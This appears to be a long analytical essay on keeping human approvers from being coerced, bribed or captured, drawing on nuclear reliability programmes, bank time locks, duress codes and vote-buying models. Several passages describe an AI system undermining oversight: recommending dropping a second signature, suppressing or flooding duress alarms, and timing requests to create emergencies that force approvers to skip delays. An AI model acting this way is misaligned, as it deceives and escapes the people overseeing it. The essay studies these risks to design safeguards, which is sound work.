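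The council accepted that a polygraph can be useful even if it can't tell truth from lies, because some people confess when they face one and others may behave better if they expect one. The council's arithmetic applies to any screening method, including software that searches employees' messages for signs of disloyalty.

### The same test on five approvers

Suppose an AI developer has five approvers and gives them the test on its stricter setting, the one that catches most spies. If they are as trustworthy as the employees in the example, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of them is a spy. The chance that at least one honest approver fails is

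1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58 per cent

The company would probably investigate an innocent person. If it dismissed everyone who failed, it would lose a fifth of its approvers each time the test failed someone wrongly. An attacker who wanted a strict approver removed might even welcome the test.

However, the approvers may be much more likely to be compromised than ordinary employees, because attackers choose them as targets. If the company had good evidence that someone had captured one of the five but didn't know which, each would have a 20 per cent chance of being the one, and failing the test would raise that to about 56 per cent. A failed test can therefore mean almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how likely betrayal was before the test.

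The company can't get that number from its five approvers. If all of them served for ten years without a known betrayal, it would have 50 person-years of evidence. Even if the company were sure it had missed nothing, that record would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between zero and about 6 per cent a year. The company also can't measure how many captured approvers the test catches without some captured approvers to try it on, so any error rate it uses has to come from other people in other jobs. Volunteers in a polygraph laboratory have little in common with someone a foreign service has spent two years recruiting.

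A small group should therefore treat a failed polygraph as a reason to look for verifiable facts, such as an unexplained deposit or an undisclosed client, and should run the same checks on people who pass. Kuo's payments to James Fondren would have been better evidence than any polygraph result.

### What other people already knew

Continuous observation should work better than a single test because colleagues see one another every day, but it depends on them reporting what they see. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, colleagues saw the warning signs and did not report them.

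In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a missile submarine technician certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. His colleagues had known that he drank too much, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem with killing. A year earlier, a certified Marine had shot himself while guarding the base. He had spoken of suicide, but the men around him thought he was joking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers. The rules did not then require peers to report them, but the Pentagon was rewriting the rules to do so.

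A rule can't easily overcome the reluctance to inform on a friend. Five approvers who work together every day will probably become friends, and each will know that reporting one of the others could end that person's career.

The case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, shows that official records can go unread too. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him with posting the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that he was responsible, but he never stood trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

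Ivins should not have had access to anthrax, whether or not he sent the letters. A panel of behavioural experts who studied his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance. He had burgled sorority houses, and in 2000 he had told a therapist about a plan to poison a young woman. The Army could have obtained the records but did not pursue them. Ivins also passed a polygraph in 2002, though the FBI later decided he had cheated. The Army brought in a formal reliability programme for biological work only after the attacks, so this was a failure of ordinary vetting. More frequent medical reviews might have revealed his history, but only if the reviewers had read his psychiatric records.

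In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to monthly proficiency tests, some by text message. Investigators had found the cheating by chance during a drugs inquiry. They eventually implicated about 100 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews, including some who had known about it and said nothing, although the officers were supposed to watch one another. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers believed their careers depended on scoring 100.

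Missile crews hold critical posts under the PRP, so commanders had certified all of these officers as reliable. A duty to report colleagues does little when half of them are involved, since anyone who reports also risks exposure. The pressure for perfect scores affected all the officers at once, which made this a common-cause failure. An AI company could produce the same result by ranking its approvers on how quickly they clear requests. Every approver would then have a reason to skim requests and no reason to report others for doing it.

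The defence secretary ordered two reviews in 2014 after incidents in the nuclear forces. The reviews found that the reliability programmes had become so complicated, and inspections so intrusive, that units focused on passing inspections rather than on whether their people were reliable. GAO reports that inspectors have since spent less time auditing records and more time asking staff how they would handle specific situations.

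### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training with the Air Force to launch nuclear missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him, reasoning that a launch officer did not need to know this.

The Air Force had a serious argument. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that crews will carry out a valid order within minutes, and an officer underground cannot investigate the president's state of mind. If each crew decided for itself whether to obey, an enemy might gamble that enough of them would refuse. Still, Hering had pointed out a real gap. Launch procedures could confirm that an order came from the president, but they gave the officer no way to judge whether the president should have given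 it.

Chatham House, a British research institute, warns that unquestioning obedience to procedure can stop military staff from using their judgement in a crisis. The PRP manual requires sound judgement, but also "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Abrams counts roughly 10,000 removals for poor attitude from 1978 onwards, with no breakdown that would separate lazy guards from officers who asked awkward questions. Under the current manual, if a commander loses confidence in someone and the second official agrees, that person must be removed, even if there are no other grounds.

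This matters more for approvers than for missile crews. A crew carries out a decision that someone else has made, while an approver makes the decision herself and is useful only if she sometimes says no. If the executives who want a model released also decide who is reliable enough to approve it, they can remove a stubborn approver for being a difficult colleague and never have to overrule her. A company that copied the nuclear programmes without changing who judges reliability would give its executives this way to capture its approvers.

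The company could let someone who doesn't gain from the approvals decide whether to remove an approver, and require a written reason whenever a removal follows a refusal. Planted errors show whether an approver reads carefully. To test whether she can refuse her boss, the company could also plant a clearly unacceptable request that has the chief executive's enthusiastic support. It would have to reward approvers who refuse the request, or the exercise would teach them to comply.

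### What the failures leave out

Defenders of the programmes can fairly complain that Drizpaul's case is better known than those of technicians who asked for help. In 1992 GAO described a system that encourages people to step aside temporarily when illness or stress might affect their judgement, and that does not treat removal as a punishment. The manual allows someone to return after treatment for alcohol problems. It also counts in a person's favour any steps they have taken to end their vulnerability to blackmail. A controller who could disclose a gambling debt on those terms would be harder to blackmail.

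Screening may also deter people who know they would fail, and no count includes them. The best evidence of deterrence comes from drug testing across the American military. The share of personnel who reported harmful effects from drug use fell from at least 13 per cent in 1980 to less than 4 per cent in 1988. Abrams credits the urine tests and strict penalties that the military introduced in this period. He notes that drug use had once been about as common in the forces as among civilians, and became less common.

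This is good evidence for drug testing, but much weaker evidence for screening people for betrayal, because there is no comparable test for bribe-taking and someone who expects to pass has little reason to be deterred.

The removal figures don't show whether the programmes work, because a conviction or a bad attitude doesn't make someone a danger to a nuclear weapon, and nobody knows what the people removed would have done if they had stayed. Abrams assumes too much in inferring from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that the nuclear forces contained at least that many unstable people at any one time. A supporter of the programmes would also assume too much by reading the same figure as 1,900 problems that commanders found and dealt with.

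### Screening staff at AI companies

AI companies have begun to screen staff, mainly to stop theft. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their checks on employees and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change a model's weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

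A background check like this resembles the first step of the PRP more than the whole programme, because it covers a person's past only up to the day of the check. Under the code, access to the weights also determines who is checked. Someone who decides whether to deploy a model may not have that access, so a company could meet the requirement and leave its most important approvers unscreened. An AI developer that wanted a system closer to the HRP could start by listing everyone whose consent can release a model or loosen its safeguards, then check them every year.

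Yearly medical and financial reviews would be very intrusive for a software company to require, and the files would list each approver's debts, illnesses and affairs, which a blackmailer could use. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on more than 21 million people. A company that keeps such files should store as little as it can and keep them away from the AI systems whose actions the approvers review.

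Even perfect vetting would only identify problems in the approver, such as debt, dishonesty or addiction. An approver with none of these can still believe a false briefing or a cloned voice. At Bybit, for example, vetting the signers would not have corrected the false information on their screens.

Vetting is weakest against someone who kidnaps a vetted person's family. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) looks for emotional stability and good social adjustment, and people with both are likely to have families they would do almost anything to protect.

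## Procedures that make a coerced approval fail

A kidnapper who holds the controller's family can probably make her consent to anything, but he gains nothing if her consent can't produce the action he wants. If he knows this beforehand, he has less reason to kidnap them.

### Time locks

By the 1870s American safes had become too strong for most burglars to open in a night. Robbers therefore kidnapped people who knew the combination and forced them to open the safe, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*. They also targeted relatives. The Berkshire Edge describes eight men invading the home of a Massachusetts bank cashier's mother and sick father.

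On the night of 25 January 1876, five masked men broke into the home of John Whittelsey, cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, and tied up his household. Moffett, in *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons*, writes that Whittelsey gave them false figures for the vault. A robber wrote the figures down and told him to repeat them, but he couldn't. They beat him for three hours, until he revealed the real combination. According to Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*, the gang left for the bank just before four, when they knew the night watchman went off duty. They took $1.6 million in cash and securities by that account, or about $1.25 million by Moffett's.

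Whittelsey used to know only half the combination to the vault, and a clerk knew the other half. William Edson, who had installed the bank's new lock, was secretly working with the gang. Two months before the robbery, he got the bank to give Whittelsey the whole combination. A supervised AI that advises a company on its paperwork could similarly recommend dropping a second signature to save time. The company should therefore treat any proposal to simplify an approval as a sensitive action.

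A time lock is a clock inside the safe that blocks the bolts until a preset hour, even for someone with the right combination. *The Glory Of American Locks*, in Invention & Technology, gives the example of a bank keeping its safe shut from Friday evening to Monday morning. The firm Sargent and Greenleaf began selling a successful model in 1874 for about $400, which could be as much as the safe cost. If Northampton's vault had stayed locked until nine, the gang would have had to hold seven people until well after daybreak and then empty the vault as the staff arrived. A man walking to work heard Mrs Whittelsey screaming at half past six, two and a half hours before the vault would have opened.

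Bankers worried at first that a broken clock would lock them out of their safes, so makers fitted two or more clock movements in case one stopped. The industry history records no lockout from a properly maintained lock of this kind. Burglars responded to time locks by blowing safes open with dynamite, according to a 1938 newspaper article in Papers Past. This was less dangerous for cashiers, because burglars with dynamite didn't need to take them hostage to open the safe.

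Robbers who learn of a time lock only when they reach the bank may still kill the cashier. In September 1876 the James gang attacked a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, and ordered the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, to open the safe. He said he couldn't because of the time lock. The safe was unlocked, but the robbers believed him and never tried it. They left with $26.70 instead of $15,000 (OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*). They also shot Heywood dead. A company that delays its approvals should therefore say so publicly, for example in its standard terms for suppliers, even if it keeps secret who watches for trouble during the delay.

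### How long a delay has to be

Suppose the hospital company holds every approved payment for T hours, and either approver can cancel it during that time. A kidnapper then has to keep the controller under his control for the whole delay, because she would cancel the payment as soon as she was free. If other people discover such a kidnapping at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it stays undiscovered is

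e^(−r × T)

With r at 0.2 and a delay of 12 hours, this is e^(−2.4), or about 9 per cent.

The formula assumes that the chance of discovery each hour stays the same however long the kidnapping lasts, and that whoever discovers the kidnapping can cancel the payment in time. The answer depends heavily on the value of r, which is a guess.

| Rate of discovery per hour | Undiscovered after 1 hour | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
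|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 9% | under 1% |

The lower rate is close to the 2 per cent an hour assumed earlier for a household held hostage. At that rate, the company would need a delay of 120 hours, or five days, to cut the kidnapper's chance to 9 per cent. Raising r is usually cheaper, for example by having a colleague meet the approver in person before each large payment goes out.

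Discovery is also much less likely at night. If r is 0.02 from eight in the evening until eight in the morning, a 12-hour delay spanning those hours leaves the kidnapper a 79 per cent chance. If the delay must also include eight working hours, and r is 0.3 during those hours, his chance falls to about 7 per cent. The company should therefore count the delay in working hours.

Delays also weaken attacks that rely on urgency, because a caller who demands payment within the hour can't have it. They do less against impersonation unless someone new looks at the payment. The employee at Arup took about a week to contact headquarters, so a 12-hour delay would have saved little if he had been the only person able to cancel. Persuasion can also outlast a delay. In one of the experiments, part of the effect remained after a month. But the controller can use the time to check the AI system's claims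 without having it answer her doubts. A delay alone doesn't protect against an approver who has taken a bribe, because he won't use the time to cancel.

A delay slows action in an emergency. The company can reduce this problem by delaying only actions that are hard to undo. It should also let any approver halt an action at once, so that refusals are never delayed.

### Duress codes

Whittelsey's false combination failed because he had made it up on the spot, whereas users prepare duress codes beforehand. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner (2008) assume that the attacker knows exactly how the system works, watches what the victim types and can force her to log in more than once. He can also make her write down every code she knows and choose which to try. The only thing he doesn't know is which codes signal duress.

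Many office alarms use two codes. Both open the door, but one, the duress code, also alerts the police. The door has to behave identically either way, because an attacker who noticed an error message or an unusual wait would know that the employee had used the duress code, and he could hurt her until she gave him the other one.

Whether an attacker gains by demanding a second code depends on what he needs. A burglar who has to avoid any alarm gains nothing, because using both codes makes the alarm certain. His best choice is to pick one at random, which works half the time. But if the duress code silently cancels an approval and the attacker needs only one genuine approval, he can make the controller approve the same payment twice with different codes, and one approval will be real.

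Clark and Hengartner propose freezing an account if someone uses two different codes within a set period. The freeze lasts longer than the attacker can stay, and it happens regardless of which code came first, so the attacker can't learn from it which one was genuine. This works against a robber who has to leave soon, but a government or an employer can wait out the freeze. They could also trigger it repeatedly to stop the approver from using the account.

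If an attacker has plenty of time, the victim needs more duress codes than the attacker can exhaust. In one of Clark and Hengartner's designs, the real password is five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words are a duress code. The system rejects anything else as a mistake, which keeps many typing errors from raising an alarm.

Social Foundations of Cryptography's *Raising an Alarm During Abductions* (2026) describes a newer design, based on fieldwork with Kenyan protesters, some of whom had survived abduction in 2024. Abductors typically forced people to unlock their phones. Entering any wrong PIN unlocks the app as usual but makes a server run by a trusted organisation send an alarm. The abductor can see everything on the phone without noticing the alarm, because only the server can check whether the PIN was right. The team has not yet decided how to limit false alarms or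 who should respond to real ones.

False alarms could easily far outnumber real ones at the hospital company. Its two approvers would together enter 2,000 codes a year. If they mistyped 2 per cent and every wrong code raised an alarm, there would be 40 false alarms a year. If someone coerced an approver once a century, about one alarm in 4,000 would be genuine. A dictionary that caught 19 out of 20 typing errors would cut false alarms to two a year, making about one alarm in 200 genuine. Even then, the people who receive the alarms would need regular practice to take one seriously.

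A genuine alarm can also endanger the person who sends it. One Kenyan protester texted a friend that he was being abducted, and the friend posted a screenshot of the message online. His abductors stopped the car, beat him and demanded the phone he had used. He still believes that only the publicity saved him. But publicity might endanger the hostages when a gang that needs secrecy is holding a controller's children. The company therefore has to agree with the police beforehand on a discreet response that puts the hostages before the money, and tell the approvers about it, because a controller who expects armed police to storm her house won't use the code.

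Little is known about how people use duress codes under threat. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) reports a survey of 281 people that found support for duress passwords in critical institutions and banking, but people who support the idea may still forget their code at gunpoint.

Duress codes work better when the company also delays acting on approvals. Without a delay, an attacker waiting for money soon notices that it hasn't arrived. If every payment takes 12 working hours, an approval cancelled by a duress code looks the same as a genuine one until the delay ends, and the police have that long to find the hostages.

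### Several approvers and one attacker

An attacker who holds both approvers, or who has bribed one and is threatening the other, can compare what they tell him. If every duress code is the real code with its last two digits swapped, an approver who cooperates can explain the pattern and expose a colleague who gives a duress code.

In *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators*, Stefanov and Atallah (2010) set the stricter requirement that the attacker be unable to tell a victim who cooperates from one who doesn't, even if he has several victims and some of them help him. They also require that users rarely send the duress signal by accident.

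A later poster, Harsha and Atallah's *Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, describes a scheme in which each user has an ordinary password and a keyword from a short list, such as the names of birds. Entering any other word from the list signals duress, and the system rejects a word that isn't on the list as a typing error.

The improved version in the poster also hides the signal from an attacker who can read everything on the company's computers. The system stores a secret number, r, in encrypted form. It can multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and at each login it replaces r with

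r × (keyword typed ÷ correct keyword)

The system stores a number, r, in an encrypted record. Logging in with the right keyword leaves r unchanged, and logging in with a wrong one alters it. The encrypted record looks different after every login, so nobody inside the company can tell whether r has changed. Only a duress authority, ideally an outside body such as the police or an alarm company, has the key to decrypt r and compare it with the original.

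Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) point out in *Chill-Pass* that duress codes also give a dishonest insider an excuse, because someone who helped an attacker could claim afterwards to have been coerced. The company can reduce this problem by making every duress signal cancel the action, so that an insider who sends one as an alibi also stops the fraud.

### Consent that nobody can prove

Election researchers have tried to design voting systems in which an attacker can't tell whether a coerced voter obeyed him. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) call such systems coercion-resistant in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*. These systems must do more than stop voters from proving how they voted, because an attacker could also order voters to abstain or to hand over their secret keys and let him vote for them.

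In one voting scheme, each voter receives a secret credential at registration and later attaches an encrypted copy to an anonymous ballot. The authorities shuffle the ballots, compare the encrypted credentials with an encrypted list of valid ones and discard ballots that don't match, without learning who cast them. A coerced voter gives the attacker a fake credential. The attacker votes with it and sees no sign that it is fake, but the authorities discard his ballot. The voter later votes with her real credential.

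Juels and colleagues assume that the attacker can't interfere while voters register, and that voters can use an anonymous channel at some point during the election. The authorities' work grows with the square of the number of voters, which restricts the scheme to small elections but would hardly matter for a handful of approvers. Other researchers later built Civitas, a prototype based on the scheme, but called it "not yet suitable" for national elections.

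The same secrecy makes bribery less attractive, because a supplier can't confirm that he got the vote he paid for. But with only two approvers, the outcome reveals much of how they voted. If the hospital company signs a contract, both consented. If it doesn't, a gang that threatened only the controller can't tell who refused. She can blame the head of purchasing, but that may put him in danger instead. A gang that threatened both knows that at least one disobeyed.

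An approval form can also leak a decision through its comment box. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in candidates from their model, because an attacker could tell each voter to write in a particular random string and then look for it in the results. An attacker who can read an approver's comments could do the same with those.

Secret votes would prevent the company from seeing which approvers sign carelessly, but it could still test them on practice cases with planted errors and record who decided what. Individual records are probably more useful than secrecy when approvers handle a thousand routine contracts a year, though secrecy may matter more for a rare decision such as releasing a powerful model.

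### The two-person rule and no-lone zones

In 1868, the inventor James Sargent patented a safe lock that could require two people with different combinations. He explained in the patent, which Hagley Museum quotes, that burglars sometimes forced "the single holder of the combination" to open the vault, and that a single holder could also rob it himself.

American nuclear forces apply the same idea to weapons and launch equipment. Their two-person rule requires two people wherever one person alone could tamper with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A *no-lone zone* is an area that nobody may occupy alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

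Requiring two approvers assumes that they are not colluding. Suppose one approver in 100 is corrupt. If approvers become corrupt independently, both members will be corrupt in one pair in 10,000. But if a corrupt approver wins over an honest partner one time in ten, the figure rises to about one in 500. People who share shifts for years learn each other's debts and grievances, so changing the pairs often and unpredictably makes collusion harder.

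The two-person rule also doesn't protect against someone who can threaten both people, as in the tiger kidnappings that defeated dual control. It depends on both people paying attention and feeling free to object, which is doubtful if one is the other's boss.

Two signatures on a contract are a weaker safeguard than a no-lone zone, because each approver can sign at home without seeing the other. If an AI developer let a model's weights be released only from a guarded room with two approvers present, a gang would have to send its victims to work, as the Belfast robbers did. Staffing such a room around the clock is expensive, but otherwise the second person may be an hour away in an emergency.

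| Measure | Violence | Urgency | Persuasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Stops it if someone is likely to discover it in time | Stops most of it | Gives time to check claims | Stops it if someone else reviews the request |
| Duress code | Can cancel the action, but may endanger hostages | No effect | No effect | Works only if the thief picks a duress code by mistake |
| Secret consent | Hides disobedience, less well in small groups | No effect | No effect | No effect |
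| No-lone zone | Forces the attacker to control two people | Helps if the second person isn't in a hurry | Helps if the second person hasn't heard the same argument | Stops anyone who can't appear in person |

None of these measures corrects a false briefing that both approvers believe.

### When the AI system carries the alarm or sets the deadline

Clark and Hengartner assume that whoever receives the duress code is honest, but admit that this is not always safe. In an election, a voter who distrusts the server will want proof that it counted her real ballot, but a coercer could use the same proof to find out which ballot was real, a problem they leave unsolved.

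If the hospital company's purchasing system checked the approvers' codes, it would detect when the controller was signalling for help and could suppress the alarm. It would have an obvious reason to suppress it if it were threatening her. It might also do so without any hostile plan, for example by treating a duress code as a typing error so that a contract could go through.

Harsha and Atallah's method would let the system process the signal without being able to read it. The system might still block every signal, perhaps by restoring an old copy of the record after each login. To detect this, the duress authority could ask approvers to send practice signals at random times, arranged by phone. With 40 practice signals a year, a system that blocked one in ten at random would have a 1.5 per cent chance of going undetected that year. The approvers also need to enter their codes on a device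 the system can't control. Otherwise, the system could send so many false alarms in their names that the company stopped responding.

Delays are vulnerable to a different kind of manipulation, because the purchasing system controls the timing of its requests. If it requests gloves only when a hospital has six hours of stock left, a 12-hour delay will leave the wards without gloves. The controller then faces a real emergency that the system created, and anyone she calls for a second opinion will find that stock is low. The company can catch this by comparing the date of each request with the date stock records first showed the need. A growing number of late requests would be a warning sign, whether the cause was manipulation or poor planning.

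The company can also keep several days' supply of gloves in reserve, so that a 12-hour delay does no harm and the system can't use a shortage as a reason to skip the delay. A reserve doesn't help in some emergencies, such as an attack on the company's computers. For those, the approvers could agree beforehand on a short list of reversible actions that the system may take at once, such as disconnecting a server, and keep the delay for everything else.

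## Whether adding approvers makes capture harder

The hospital company has two approvers, and an attacker who captures both can get any contract signed. Whether appointing five would make capture harder depends on how many of the five must consent, what information they share and how an attacker can pay them.

### Counting the votes an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of capturing any one approver, and that his success with one doesn't change his chances with the others. If at least three of the five must consent, he has to capture three, four or all five. There are ten possible groups of three, five groups of four and one group of five, so his chance is

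10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

An attacker who instead wants to block a contract has to capture enough approvers to leave the company short of consents. With five approvers, that takes three people if three must consent, but only one if all five must.

| Approvers who must consent | Chance that he can force an approval | Chance that he can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
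| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring all five approvers to agree makes a bad approval almost impossible to force, but gives the attacker a 41 per cent chance of getting a veto. A supplier could use a veto to keep out a cheaper rival. At an AI developer, one captured approver could block a retraining run meant to correct a model's behaviour. A developer can avoid this by requiring all five approvers to release a model but only one to suspend it.

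Adding approvers makes capture harder only if the number of required consents also rises. If the company grew from five approvers to ten and still required three consents, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 0.9 to 7 per cent. A majority rule raises the requirement automatically, but it protects the company only if each approver is more likely to resist than to give way. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of capturing each approver would capture a majority of five 68 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 73 per cent of the time.

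### One briefing for five readers

These figures assume that each capture is a separate event, but one misleading briefing could win all five votes. Suppose this common cause has a probability of 5 per cent. Under a three-of-five rule, the attacker's chance becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

which is nearly seven times as high as before. Under unanimity it goes from one in 100,000 to one in 20.

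Adding approvers can't bring the figure below 5 per cent. With nine approvers and a majority of five, it is 5.1 per cent. Keeping five approvers but halving the probability of the common cause to 2.5 per cent would cut the figure to 3.3 per cent. The company would therefore gain more from a second source of information than from four more people reading the first one.

Even careful approvers can all be swayed by the same information, so adding more of them reduces the risk of manipulation only up to a point. If the AI system recommends contracts that pass a lax test, as in the Bayesian persuasion example, five approvers who reason correctly will all consent for the same sensible reason. Bybit's signers likewise all relied on the same false display.

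### The Ronin theft

In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. If the thieves had had an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each validator, they would have succeeded about once in 1,100 attempts.

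But Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, ran a fifth. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a huge number of users, so Axie DAO agreed to let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. Ronin's *Community Alert* says the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. ForkLog reports that the thieves got into Sky Mavis's systems by phishing one of its employees. From there they could obtain all five signatures.

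The number of signatures matters less than the number of separate parties who control them. If we again assume a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each organisation, the thieves' chance of success was 10 per cent, because they had to break into only one. If someone had revoked the old permission, the thieves would also have needed one of the other five validators, and their chance would have been about 4 per cent if five separate organisations ran those validators. That is still far more than one in 1,100, so the forgotten permission was only part of the problem.

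Ronin's operators didn't notice the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't, according to Fortune (2022). Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine. Thieves who took over Sky Mavis's four validators would now need four of the other five, but any two validators could block every withdrawal by failing or refusing to approve it. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reports that the company also planned to expand to 100 validators. Adding validators makes capture harder only if many different parties run them and the threshold rises too.

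Axie DAO gave up its independence to help a busy partner. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman describes the general problem that when security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers get around it, for instance by propping open a locked door. Five approvers with a backlog might similarly let one colleague sign for the others during holidays, and the company would still count five signatures.

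### How to buy a majority for almost nothing

A group of approvers may cost less to bribe than a single approver, even if they have nothing in common. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at almost no cost if he can pay more for decisive votes than for others.

Suppose a supplier wants five approvers to pass a bad contract by majority vote. Each approver would lose $100 if it passed. The supplier promises each one $101 for a pivotal yes vote (one without which the contract would have failed) and $1 for any other yes vote. Each approver then faces these payoffs:

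| Other approvers who vote yes | Her result if she votes no | Her result if she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | $0 | +$1 |
| Two | $0 | −$100 + $101 = +$1 |
| Three or four | −$100 | −$100 + $1 = −$99 |

Each approver is a dollar better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so no single vote decides the outcome, and the supplier pays $5 in total. After the bribes, the approvers lose $495 between them. The supplier would have had to pay $101 to bribe a single approver who stood to lose as much as each of the five.

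Understanding the scheme or discussing it doesn't help the approvers. If all five promise one another to vote no, each still gains a dollar by breaking the promise. But if the company requires unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, and the supplier has to pay each approver $101, for a total of $505.

The scheme can also work with threats, although Dal Bó considers only payments. A criminal could threaten to do $101 worth of harm to any approver whose no vote stops the contract, and $1 worth to anyone else who votes no. If the approvers believe him, all five vote yes and he doesn't have to carry out any threat.

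### What breaks the scheme

If votes are secret, the supplier can pay only according to the result. He must then promise three approvers slightly more than they would lose, or about $303. The three who accept still impose a loss on the two who don't, so secrecy makes capture more expensive but doesn't always prevent it.

Approvers must also believe the briber's promises. If an approver thinks he would pay the $101 only half the time, a pivotal yes costs her $100 and brings in about $50 on average, so voting yes is no longer her better choice in every case. Dal Bó assumes that the briber can commit to paying, for example because he deals with one committee after another and wants a reputation for it. A regular supplier might earn some trust by paying the $1 bribes. But if the scheme works, no approver is ever owed the $101, so nobody learns whether he would have paid it.

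Personal responsibility also raises the price of buying votes. Suppose voting yes costs each approver the equivalent of another $20 whether or not the contract passes, because it troubles her conscience or the company holds it against her. The supplier now has to offer $21 instead of $1 for an ordinary yes vote, so the total rises from $5 to $105, which is still less than the price under secret voting. Dal Bó's 2004 draft of *Bribing Voters* concludes that secrecy is the better protection unless the pressure of personal accountability is strong and well informed. If that pressure is strong enough, open votes cost as much to buy as secret ones, and they also show which approvers to replace.

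The draft also considers letting a committee decide by secret ballot, before it votes on a proposal, to require unanimity. If any one of the five approvers could demand the switch, the supplier would have to pay about $500. If three had to agree, he would pay about $300, and if all five had to, about $100. The first version effectively gives every approver a veto, so it has the problem that any one of them can block a proposal.

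The best practical argument for a larger body is that someone may report the bribe, a risk Dal Bó's model leaves out. Suppose each approver the supplier approaches has a 20 per cent chance of reporting him. The pivotal scheme saves him money on bribes, but it needs at least four yes votes, because with only three every yes would be pivotal. If he approaches four people, the chance that at least one reports him is 59 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single approver.

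There is little evidence that people actually use pivotal bribes. Dal Bó offers costless capture as one explanation for why some American interest groups seem to gain benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spend on politics, but he doesn't document a case. A closer example is the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who was accused of trying to bribe a jury. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a witness's testimony suggests that Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the rest. A juror who believed that would expect her vote to make little difference and might sell it cheaply. An approver has reason to be suspicious of anyone who tells her that her colleagues have already agreed.

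### When someone else pays for refusals

A supplier has a harder task if a rival is willing to pay approvers to vote no. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) study two vote buyers, where the second can respond after seeing the first's offers.

Suppose the five approvers don't care about the contract and take the higher offer, and a rival would spend up to $300 to block the contract. If the supplier bribes only three approvers, the rival needs to win back just one, so the supplier must pay each of the three $300. If he bribes all five, the rival has to win back three and can spend only $100 on each.

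| Approvers the supplier bribes | Votes the rival must win back | Bribe to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $300 | $900 |
| 4 | 2 | $150 | $600 |
| 5 | 3 | $100 | $500 |

In both this model and Dal Bó's, a briber may therefore buy more votes than he needs. The extra votes make everyone's vote worth less in Dal Bó's model, while here they protect the majority from a counter-offer. Banks later showed in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000) that Groseclose and Snyder were wrong about when a bare majority is cheapest. They acknowledged the mistake and repaired the result with an extra assumption in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000). The example above doesn't depend on that point.

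Adding approvers makes capture slightly more expensive when a rival is spending against the supplier. If the rival again has $300, the supplier would pay $300 to capture one approver, $500 for a majority of five and $540 for a majority of nine. The price would stay below $600 however many approvers the company added. The rival's budget matters more, because doubling it doubles the price. The company can act as the rival itself by promising to beat any bribe an approver reports, but it would have to demand proof, since approvers might otherwise invent bribes.

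### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One of them might be an insider, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers might become overconfident.

Guards are a source of insider crime. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In 1984 the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi was assassinated by two of her bodyguards, one a long-serving favourite and the other newly added. About 10 per cent of the crimes in one database involved several insiders working together, which suggests that one approver's betrayal may not be independent of another's.

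A new approver also gets access to sensitive information. She may see the duty rota, the briefings and her colleagues' worries about money, and she can pass these on without anyone's consent. A spy could tell a kidnapper whose family to threaten, even if a strict voting rule stops her from approving anything alone. If each approver has a 1 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of having at least one spy rises from about 2 per cent with two approvers to 5 per cent with five and 18 per cent with twenty.

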